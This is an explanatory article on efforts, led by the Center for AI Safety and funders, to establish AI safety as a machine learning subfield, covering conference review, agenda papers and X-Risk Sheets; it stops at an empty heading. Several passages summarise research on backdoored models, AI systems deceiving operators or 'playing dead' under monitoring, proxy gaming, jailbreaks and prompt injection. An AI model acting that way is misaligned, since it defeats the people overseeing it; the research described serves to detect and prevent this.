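# Campaigns to make safety a recognized subfield of machine learning research

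## How does machine learning research decide what counts as a subfield?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues a goal nobody intended. From about 2018, a number of nonprofits, foundations and researchers tried to make it an ordinary academic research area within machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data and the source of nearly all current AI systems. They wrote lists of open problems, ran courses, competitions and conference workshops, lent out computing power, and paid for university laboratories and doctoral students. This work is usually called field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or standing of the researchers in an area rather than doing the research itself.

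Three organizations did much of the organizing and funding. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, ran many of the programs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), also a nonprofit, funds work on AI risk, campaigns on the issue, and runs the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for young researchers.

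Researchers define safety research differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides it into four problems: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the dangers of how people deploy them. Others tie it closely to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that this framing may shut out researchers who approach safety from another angle. Before 2019, much of the work that its authors called AI safety appeared outside academic publishing, in technical reports from nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Academics had been publishing for years on problems that now often count as safety, such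 as tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, but few of them used the word.

A forum post, however good, does very little for an academic career, and the reasons lie in how machine learning publishes.

### Conferences ahead of journals

Academics in machine learning establish subfields piecemeal, without a central authority, by accepting papers on a topic, hiring the people who write them and teaching the results to students. Most of these decisions rely on what a few conferences publish.

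Computing is unusual among the sciences in treating conference papers as its main publications. In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work they will publish later, and the journal article is what counts. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), guidance for universities written on behalf of the Computing Research Association, describes peer-reviewed conferences as the primary venue, on par with journals or preferred to them.

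Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, traced how computer science came to publish so much of its research at conferences. Conferences kept researchers in the small early field in touch with one another, and industrial researchers cared more about presenting at a national meeting than about publishing in a journal. As the field grew, conference proceedings had room for papers that journals could not keep up with. By the late 1980s, reviewed proceedings circulated about as widely as journals, so subfields that already published their best work at conferences had little reason to switch to journals. The account rests partly on interviews with only eight professors, but the pattern it explains is clear from publication data. Slightly over half of the 4.9 million publications in dblp, a large computer science database, are conference papers.

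The most important general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, called "the main conferences" from here on. All three have grown greatly over the past decade. ICML's attendance, for example, rose from 2,429 in 2017 to more than 20,000 in 2026. The main conferences reject most submissions. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5 percent, and submissions had more than doubled since 2020. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6 percent. ICLR (2026) reported 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4 percent, but authors withdrew about 5,000 of those submissions, so the rate among papers that reached a decision was nearer 39 percent.

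Machine learning has journals, but they seem to rank below its conferences. NeurIPS (2026) gave poster slots at its December 2026 meeting to 88 papers from three machine learning and statistics journals, to make the papers more visible.

### Who reviews the papers

The reviewers are mostly other authors. Authors submit papers without their names, and several anonymous reviewers score each paper and write comments. After the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves and with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. Senior area chairs and program chairs resolve disputed cases.

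Reviewing is unpaid, and conferences this large make some of it compulsory. For 2026, ICML required anyone with four or more submissions to review unless they obtained an exemption, and aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers. Under the NeurIPS main track handbook, chairs can reject a researcher's own papers for gross negligence in reviewing other people's, and they did so in 11 cases in 2025.

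ICML also limits who may judge papers. A reviewer needs the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers, as a primary author, in a related venue. An area chair must have the seniority of an assistant professor or the equivalent in industry. These rules are sensible, but they disadvantage new topics. If few people have published on a topic at such venues, few qualified reviewers will know its literature, and its papers will go to people who cannot easily judge whether the results are new or the problems important. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2025, writing that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming.

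Peer review is inconsistent even for established topics. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, then the program chairs of NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyzed the results. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some disagreement is expected when three quarters of papers are rejected, but the overlap was still low enough to surprise people. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Among accepted papers, scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, they had some correlation, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process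 was good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones.

The acceptance or rejection of a single safety paper is very little evidence of whether machine learning researchers are prejudiced against safety or have changed their minds about it. Only counts of many papers over several years are of much use in judging the safety campaigns.

### Why a student needs main-track papers

A conference's main track consists of its fully reviewed papers, as distinct from its workshops, competitions and social events. Abeba Birhane, who annotated 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers with colleagues for *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), calls acceptance at these conferences a "valuable commodity" for evaluating researchers. Conference acceptance also counts in tenure decisions, when a university decides whether to keep a junior professor permanently. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure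 Guidelines*, for example, recognize conferences as the typical premier venue, and the department gives the college's tenure committee the Computing Research Association's guidance so that professors from other disciplines will understand why.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that because the selection of papers is so noisy, the community should put less weight on top-tier papers when it assesses individuals. But a doctoral student cannot wait for the community to take that advice. Amato and colleagues note that in some areas of computing a doctorate yields two or three papers, while in others a student may publish several a year. A student in an area where papers are few who spends two years on a topic that reviewers do not recognize may put most of a thesis at risk. A junior professor faces the same risk and is also responsible for students who face it.

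Birhane points out that researchers write their submissions to win the approval of the community, and of its reviewers in particular. Reviewers' tastes therefore affect which topics researchers choose, well before any review, and a topic can stay small because people expect it to be hard to publish, even if nobody objects to it.

Newcomers may now find entry a little harder. To limit the number of submissions to its 2027 conference, ICLR has capped every author at 20 papers and those it classes as new authors at one.

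### Workshops, competitions and socials

The main conferences also offer easier ways in, and the safety campaigns used all of them.

The workshop, a one-day meeting on a single theme, is the closest thing machine learning conferences have to an official way of starting a subfield. Volunteers propose it, and if the conference accepts, they choose the speakers, call for papers and recruit their own reviewers. For NeurIPS, the main proposal is at most three pages. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask proposers to explain why the workshop needs to happen now and how it differs from the hundreds held before. They also want workshops to build communities and clarify the essential questions of a subfield.

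Getting a workshop is about as hard as getting a paper accepted. For 2026, NeurIPS took 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22 percent. But one accepted workshop gives a topic a room, a program and an audience, which no single paper does. NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they do not appear in the proceedings, and a hiring committee that counts publications will usually pass over them. However, authors may submit the same work to the main track, so a student can try out an idea at a workshop without giving up the chance to publish it there.

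In a competition, the organizers publish a task, data and a scoring rule, and teams try to get the best score. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to judge competition proposals as infrastructure for the field rather than as research papers, and to consider, among other things, their lasting value to the community. A good competition can produce a dataset that people keep using after it ends.

Socials require the least from their organizers. NeurIPS (2026) describes them as community-led events, outside the technical program, where people meet and find collaborators. They produce no papers, but they can matter to a researcher who is the only person in their department interested in a topic.

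### Signs that a topic has become a subfield

Since there is no official register, one has to look for outward signs. Seven seem both observable and hard to explain away all at once:

- The calls for papers name the topic as a subject area, so that authors can see their work is welcome.
- Workshops on it recur. At NeurIPS a workshop's place in a series neither helps nor hurts a new proposal, so each return means that a new set of reviewers found the topic worth a day. The 2026 program has an eighth workshop on robot learning and a sixth on mathematical reasoning.
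- Separate research groups use the same benchmarks, meaning fixed tests that let them compare methods by score.
- There is a textbook, and universities teach courses on the topic, so a student can learn it without already knowing someone who works on it.
- Funders set money aside for it, and a professor can apply without disguising the proposal as something else.
- Professors take on doctoral students to work on it.
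- The conferences have enough reviewers who know its literature.

These are the tests for the safety campaigns in everything that follows. They are not equally good tests.

A rich foundation can buy some signs of a subfield, such as a course, a benchmark, a prize or a fellowship, so their existence shows only that somebody paid for them. What happens after the money stops is better evidence, as is whether people with no connection to the funder use its benchmarks or teach from its textbooks. Money has less direct influence on main-track conference acceptances and recurring workshops, because these depend on the judgment of unpaid strangers. Knowledgeable reviewers are probably the best sign, but the hardest to observe. The closest substitute is the number of people who have published on the topic often enough to qualify as reviewers.

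A conference's list of subject areas is an imperfect guide to what counts as a subfield. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 areas, which include neither safety nor interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Yet NeurIPS accepted at least two workshops with "interpretability" in the title for the same year. Official wording also tends to lag behind practice. Bouma-Sims argues that professions change through the choices of many individuals and write down the rules years afterwards. The Computing Research Association issued its first memo telling universities to take conference papers seriously in 1999, well over a decade after computer scientists had started doing so.

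## Why did organizers try to win over machine learning academics?

Dan Hendrycks set out the strategy in 2021, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley and before the Center for AI Safety existed. He and his coauthors had just released *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper for machine learning researchers, most of whom did not follow AI safety research. He explained their aims in a comment for *Alignment Newsletter* 167 (2021), a digest for people already following the field.

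### A third of the field

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He thought the open problems needed thousands of people. Many of the people worried about AI risk at the time came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but the movement was far too small to supply that many researchers.

He wanted such a large community for two main reasons. It would make safety methods cheaper, so developers would adopt them more readily. He also expected safety to improve through many small gains, which a few researchers could not produce alone, however good their intentions. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar case to academics, arguing that researchers who start early can build safety into a system while its design can still change, and that regulators can demand more once solutions exist.

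Hendrycks planned to offer academics interesting problems and try to make sure that good work on them earned prestige, because he did not expect philosophy to win them over. He thought agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can, would not attract enough people in time. He expected researchers to take unfamiliar risks more seriously once they were working on risks that already existed. He also told the newsletter's readers to stop sneering at work on near-term problems and to welcome able researchers who had never posted on an internet forum.

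In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave to work with him, expanded the strategy into *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of forum posts. They added perhaps the best argument for investing in academics rather than in particular techniques. Machine learning researchers regularly abandon their methods, but people, datasets and research habits tend to last longer. Someone who cared about safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm still useful in 2022, but could have trained students who had become professors by then.

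A point in the same posts weakens this argument. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that some universities had fallen behind because they had hired so many experts in older methods, whose skills did not carry over to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The skills of some of the imagined safety professors of 2009 would not have carried over either.

### Borrowing the habits of machine learning

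*Pragmatic AI Safety* rests on three "pillars": adopting the research habits of machine learning, avoiding making AI more capable in the name of safety, and attending to the institutions and incentives around AI as well as the technology. Hendrycks and Woodside offered this approach to add to existing safety research rather than replace it.

Researchers begin by choosing a small problem that resembles the large one. An engineer designing a racing bicycle, for example, tests it in a wind tunnel, which is simpler than a road but similar enough to be informative. Researchers then agree on a metric, so that many people can work on the problem at once and notice even slight progress. The field spreads its effort over a range of topics, and individuals build long track records by persuading anonymous reviewers that their work is worth publishing.

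Hendrycks and Woodside cited the 2014 NeurIPS experiment on inconsistent reviewing, and complained that reviewers favor complicated methods over simple ones that work. They still preferred peer review to "trial by upvote", the way forum posts gain attention. Computer scientists rarely criticize one another's work openly, so anonymous reviews may be the only blunt criticism a young researcher gets.

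One forum reader objected that this reduced safety to finding good metrics and suggested that machine learning researchers could make progress on alignment without really changing what they did. The reader argued that plenty of people already did iterative engineering, and that safety needed theory that could reveal risks no benchmark measures. Woodside replied that researchers had produced little usable theory of deep learning, so he did not expect much of it for safety either. He granted that proofs, if anyone could supply them, would leave less room for error than experiments. The reader answered that theorists had predicted some failures, including ways of attacking image classifiers, before anyone saw them in real systems. A campaign that hopes to recruit thousands of researchers has to offer work they know how to do, whoever is right about theory.

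Another reader questioned the portfolio, arguing that investors diversify because they will accept lower expected returns to reduce variance, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe should care only about making it as unlikely as possible. The reader still thought a spread of topics was probably worthwhile, because it would help researchers learn which ones were promising.

### Capabilities externalities

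A capabilities externality is the extent to which research meant to improve safety also makes AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Woodside considered it a drawback because it could bring AGI, and the dangers they expected from it, sooner. They counted prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency among general capabilities, but not skill in a specialized application like climate modeling.

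Hendrycks and Woodside's clearest example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike its training data. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and by how well they detected anomalies. More accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more accurate classifier, which somebody else would probably have built anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that improved detection by more than the gain in accuracy predicted. They also thought such methods would eventually be needed, because on their trend line even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 percent on the detection measure, where guessing scores 50.

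This standard counts against some popular alignment research. Training a model on human preferences is a common way to make it behave as people want, but it also tends to increase capability because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended teaching models moral values instead. In the fifth post of the sequence, they similarly favored honesty over truthfulness (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022). An honest model asserts only what it believes, but a truthful model must also be right, and making models right more often is ordinary capabilities research.

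The organizers wanted researchers who claimed to have improved safety to measure the effect on general capabilities as well, rather than rely on intuition. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a companion paper, provided a form called an X-Risk Sheet for researchers to analyze how their own papers affected existential risk.

The rule matters more for a mass campaign than for a small group. A researcher who fears AGI may consider whether a gain in safety is worth a small gain in capabilities. Thousands of recruits who do not share that fear have little reason to, and the field rewards them for improving capabilities. So Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that safety research that advances capabilities could not safely spread to the wider community. They allowed that exceptions might become reasonable if safety work became impossible without such advances.

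Some forum readers doubted the rule or its chances of success. One was more sympathetic to a narrower version, under which developers should not hurry to build bigger models just to study their safety problems sooner. Another asked who would enforce restraint while companies and countries were competing. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal posted on a forum, raised the opposite worry, that safety researchers were too relaxed about capabilities. Its author knew of no thorough attempt to work out when safety researchers should worry about advancing capabilities, and suspected that some of them did not want to find out because they might have to give up their projects. Other researchers later tested whether safety benchmarks can be separated from general capability at all.

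### Recruits who do not share the motive

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to reduce existential risk, and they planned to rely largely on researchers who were not thinking about it. They considered many of their topics suitable for people with other motives. But they warned that research with only an indirect connection to existential risk can drift away from it, especially if the people doing it never cared about that risk. Even researchers who cared at first might come to pursue a proxy for its own sake.

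They answered that researchers and grantmakers who did care should maintain the field and keep its work relevant. This is in tension with the rest of the plan, because as safety becomes a more normal subfield, its direction depends more on anonymous reviewers and on what students find interesting. A small group of founders could not supervise a third of machine learning. Funders have more influence, but mainly over researchers who need their money.

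Good metrics reduce the need for supervision, because someone who only wants the best score on a well-designed test still has to make progress on the problem. However, Hendrycks and Woodside described ways researchers get around metrics, such as setting a record on one measure while doing worse on another, or leaving out a dataset on which their method performed badly. They also thought researchers cared more about whether a problem was interesting than whether solving it was useful, and blamed this for some of the field's fads. Using interesting problems to recruit researchers will probably bring some of those fads into safety research.

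Hendrycks and Woodside's own figures also weaken the case for recruiting as many researchers as possible. Among researchers who were first author of a paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the leading 1 percent received 35.5 percent of the citations to such papers. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that most researchers have essentially no impact. If so, the best reason to recruit widely is that nobody can reliably identify the exceptional few in advance. They also wanted to reach established leaders, because they expected a very small number of people to decide what research the most advanced systems were used for. They believed that most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety.

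Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, writing from outside CAIS, discussed its competition on Trojans in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Trojans, or backdoors, are hidden behaviors planted in a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The organizers hoped that finding them would be practice for finding deception in advanced AI. Larsen and Lifland worried that contestants would use whatever won the competition, even if it would be useless on AGI. But they considered it "robustly good" to engage machine learning researchers, because this would improve discussion of the risk and help steer companies and governments away from building AGI unsafely. Recruits could bring these benefits even if their research was mediocre, but only if they had heard about the risk.

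### One set of reasons for academics, another for forum readers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* said little to academics about existential risk. In his comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks said that he and his coauthors had left out "AGI" to avoid alienating readers, and had kept existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He then gave the newsletter's readers the existential reason for each problem in the paper. For backdoors, the paper gave the example of a face-recognition system that might open a building to anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Hendrycks told newsletter readers that work on backdoors might help with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

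Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that much of the paper's academic audience would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. Elsewhere in the sequence, they said that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of safety, and that raising superintelligence too early could damage a researcher's social standing or turn people against the subject.

The omission seems a fairly small failing in candor. Hendrycks explained it publicly under his own name, and the reasons the paper did give were true. A face-recognition system with a backdoor is defective whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, and Hendrycks valued problems that mattered both now and later. But he and his coauthors decided what to leave out by guessing what readers would dismiss, and a student choosing a thesis topic might reasonably want to know why its promoters considered it so important.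 The practical harm may have been more serious, because researchers who do not know what their work is ultimately for cannot notice when it has stopped serving that purpose.

There is a little evidence on whether academics needed such careful handling. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at the main 2021 conferences. The researchers preferred technical readings written for a machine learning audience to more philosophical ones, much as Hendrycks had assumed. It is less clear that they disliked existential risk as a subject. A forum reader pointed out that two unpopular essays were perhaps the most direct about it, but one of them took more than an hour to read. The same reader feared that gentler introductions would persuade more people but leave them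 working on less relevant topics.

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, including the alignment problem. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who agree to such an interview may be unusually open-minded, but evidently at least some researchers would listen when someone made the argument to them directly.

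The organizers soon began making the case about existential risk directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, written largely for mainstream machine learning researchers, came out in June 2022. The reason given to forum readers was that discussion of AGI was becoming normal in the field, which made careful discussion of existential risk more feasible. Oliver Zhang, recruiting staff for CAIS, described its mission as promoting "safety and x-risk" among machine learning researchers, and hoped that most of them would come to know the arguments. In a February 2023 workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks spoke of existential stakes before inviting his audience to work on empirical problems. By that June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) were treating catastrophe as their main subject in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. *X-Risk Analysis* appeared only about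 nine months after *Unsolved Problems* and before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the organizers first became more open.

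## What problems did the agenda papers ask academics to solve?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* set out twelve problems for machine learning researchers and suggested ways to start on each. Hendrycks wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. It revised and expanded the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published in 2016. Hendrycks told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that he had begun collecting ideas five years earlier. He thought a version written in 2020 would have been far more confused, because it took about a year to reorient after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3.

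### Four areas and twelve problems

The four areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which Hendrycks and colleagues later renamed systemic safety. Each reduces risk in a different way, and the researchers explained most of them using the example of a wet floor. Systemic safety is like drying the floor with a fan, because it removes a hazard from the surroundings. Monitoring is like heeding a warning sign, because it reduces exposure to the hazard. Robustness is like youth, because a fall harms a young adult less than an old person. Alignment keeps an AI system from creating hazards itself.

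Robustness research tries to build models that keep working when something unusual happens or somebody attacks them. One problem is tail risk, the danger from rare but extreme events. A self-driving car should obey a stop sign at an intersection but ignore one on a shirt or an open gate, and even enormous driving datasets have not made cars reliable in such cases. The other problem is adversarial robustness. Researchers mostly studied attackers who add a change δ to an image and must keep its size, ‖δ‖ₚ, within a small limit ε. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that the field was concentrating too heavily on this simplified problem. Someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past a filter can rotate it, which exceeds the limit but may still fool the filter. An academic could start by training a classifier to resist some distortions and then testing it on others that were not in its training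 data.

Monitoring research helps people notice hazards and inspect models. It includes anomaly detection and "representative outputs", which means getting models to convey accurately what they know. Hendrycks and colleagues put calibration and honesty under this heading. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*, the events it assigns probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For example, it should rain 70 percent of the times the model forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain.

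The remaining monitoring problem is hidden functionality. It includes both backdoors planted by attackers and abilities that nobody intended, such as the arithmetic that larger GPT-3 models learned. One suggested task is to hide a function in a model and test whether a detection method can find it. The method is easy to score because the researcher knows what was hidden.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" described alignment as getting models to represent human values and pursue them safely. It listed five problems: learning values that are hard to specify, turning that knowledge into action, preventing models from gaming proxies, clarifying which values to pursue, and avoiding unintended consequences. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. An agent gamed one in a boat-racing game, where it got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. To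 make a model that scores behavior harder to game, a researcher could use a second model to search for bad behavior that scores well, then use the results to fix the scoring model.

The oddest proposal was value clarification. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted machines that could do moral philosophy at an expert level, and suggested starting with the philosophy olympiad or with predicting how influential a philosophy paper would be.

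Systemic safety uses machine learning to address dangers in the environment where AI systems operate. Its two problems are defending computers against attack and helping leaders make better decisions in a crisis. To work on the second problem, a researcher could give a forecasting model only the information available before a historical event and test whether it predicts what happened.

Some of these tasks are more ready for a student to take on than others. The robustness task needs little more than a standard dataset and a score, while nobody had agreed on how to score progress in moral philosophy.

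### Ratings and a strategy

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues gave every problem one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The table shows the dots as numbers.

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
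| Monitoring | Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | 2 | 2 | 2 |

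A 1 for neglectedness means that a problem was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and a 3 means that few papers on it appeared there consistently. A 3 for tractability means that a large effort would pay off and that easy gains remained. Every problem scored at least 2 for importance, which means that progress on it would directly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe. The paper mostly leaves existential risk implicit, but its appendix shows that this risk determined the ratings.

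The authors called the ratings a rough sketch, which seems right. Hendrycks recalled that well-informed commenters on drafts often made opposite suggestions, with some calling certain alignment problems unimportant and others calling the same ones the most critical. The authors did not add up the dots, but anomaly detection and cybersecurity have the highest totals, with 8 out of 9. Hendrycks had been publishing on anomaly detection since 2017, so he knew the subject well but was hardly neutral about it. In 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika lowered its tractability to 2 and raised the importance of adversarial robustness to 3.

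The appendix also warned against following the ratings mechanically. A newcomer may do better on a popular problem with obvious next steps than on a neglected one where nobody knows how to proceed, and the neglected problems will become crowded if everyone moves to them.

The paper ended with a four-part strategy for the community. It proposed training people who could build safety measures into advanced systems, and maintaining a research community that would look for new hazards and make safety methods cheaper. It also proposed establishing standards and practices such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and forming partnerships among universities, companies and governments. It did not specify who would pay for any of this or what should come first. According to the paper, success would depend on a large and capable research community whichever problems turned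 out to matter most, and on that view, attracting people mattered more than getting the list right.

### One problem, two motives

The case for working on anomaly detection could change a lot with the audience. In the academic paper, Hendrycks and colleagues began with organizations that manage dangerous equipment well, such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that people running powerful AI systems will need similar caution, and that detectors can warn them of trouble. A useful detector catches most hazards but raises few false alarms, because operators who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore the detector. Detectors could also flag people using AI for new kinds of cyberattack or weapons research.

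The authors wrote that anomaly detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise if they had not seen such noise before. They suggested that researchers could also apply detectors to malware and biosafety, trace where an anomaly came from, or separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth forum post in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, covers much the same problems for readers worried about human extinction. In it, Hendrycks and Woodside imagined an anomaly detector that would spot a rogue AI system early enough for people to stop it. The detector might also reveal a system that was deceiving its operators, find engineered germs by continually scanning hospitals, or warn of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

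A student could run the same first experiment for either reason. The student trains a classifier on one set of pictures, shows it pictures from elsewhere, and measures how often it gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. But the two motives lead to different later experiments, because a deceptive AI system might try hard to seem normal, which an unfamiliar photograph does not do. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that researchers paid little attention to anomalies designed to escape detection. Someone with only the ordinary motive could therefore spend years improving detectors without studying this case, which mattered most to the forum's readers.

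Unlike the academic paper, the post lists criticisms of each problem. One criticism of anomaly detection is that nobody may be able to stop a rogue system by the time it is detected. Another is that better detectors could help a totalitarian government. Hendrycks and Woodside did not endorse all the criticisms, but a student choosing a thesis topic would have found them useful.

In the academic paper's discussion of hidden functionality, Hendrycks and colleagues described simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected monitoring, and warned that advanced systems might learn to deceive people because doing so won approval. They presented deception as one concern among many.

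### A form for authors

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed ideas from engineers who manage other dangerous systems, including the rough equation risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. They also measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Engineers can stop at some acceptable level for most products, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that this does not apply to extinction, which can happen only once, and that under a simple model each extra nine would make civilization last ten times longer on average.

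"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" describes eight speculative dangers, among them AI weapons, people losing the ability to govern themselves as they hand over more tasks to machines, and systems that seek power. It includes an X-Risk Sheet, which has 15 questions for authors to answer about how a particular paper relates to such dangers.

Authors first explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, including which hazards it affects directly and which contributing factors indirectly. They also describe a future situation in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life. They then tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as dependence on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that commercial competition would discourage anyone from using.

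The next six questions concern capabilities. Authors explain why the work improves safety more than general ability, then must give a counterargument by naming a way it could hasten dangerous AI. Other boxes cover work that advances ordinary capabilities research or improves any of a long list of general skills, including helpfulness. The last question is for anything else.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, at least two of them their own. One was *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which uses 25 text adventure games to test whether artificial agents behave morally. When asked how the work might speed up AI, they disclosed that they had made it faster to generate text with the language model GPT-2. They judged the effect small because other tools already offered similar speed. The sheet was most useful in cases like this, where readers learned something that authors have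 little reason to mention.

The sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training is less reassuring. The original researchers trained image classifiers to resist small changes to pictures. Hendrycks and Mazeika connected this to a future AI system that pursues a flawed measure of human values and exploits the flaws. They conceded that the measure of distance used for pictures might be irrelevant there, but argued that the training method could still carry over. It might, but an inventive author could make a similar argument for many papers. Authors also fill out the form for their own papers, so its value depends on whether anyone checks the answers. Workshop organizers later offered prizes for such analyses, which gave reviewers a reason to read them.

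### Which problems researchers took up

Some of the listed problems were already active research areas, so work on them is not evidence that academics responded to the agenda. Adversarial robustness was one of the most popular topics in machine learning by 2021, and Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that many people worked on calibration and anomaly detection.

Later agendas give some idea of what happened to the rest, although they list what their authors want studied, which may differ from what researchers do study. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) devotes one of its 18 challenges to backdoors and poisoned training data. Another covers two kinds of adversarial attack: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions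 hidden in the material a model reads. Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended studying attacks on images in 2022 because attacks on text were weaker, but within two years attacks on text had become a central security problem.

Testing for dangerous capabilities grew much more. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups start scanning models for hazardous abilities. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and six other researchers later drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which has one section on assessing dangerous capabilities and another on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Staff from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea contributed to it. Cybersecurity is also now a leading concern, although Hendrycks and colleagues found very little research applying deep learning to it in 2021. In *The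 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

Automated moral philosophy received the least attention. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that no one was working on it, and it has no heading in any of these later agendas. Anwar and colleagues asked how to justify the values that developers build into models and how to manage conflicts between those values, but they posed these as questions for people, not AI systems, to answer. Rare events, calibration and anomaly detection do not appear in any of their 18 headings either. Researchers may well have continued to work on those topics, but Anwar and colleagues did not organize their agenda for language models around them.

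The clearest omission from the 2021 list was interpretability. Hendrycks told newsletter readers that he and his coauthors had preferred narrower problems, such as honesty, to a broad call for interpretability research. In the 2022 forum post, he and Woodside gave the area the lowest score for both neglectedness and tractability, and complained that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American defense research agency, had produced nothing solid. Researchers kept working on it, and Anwar and colleagues divided their challenge on interpretability into eleven parts. But they shared some of the earlier doubts, writing that tools were either absent or unfaithful to what models do.

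### How later agendas differ

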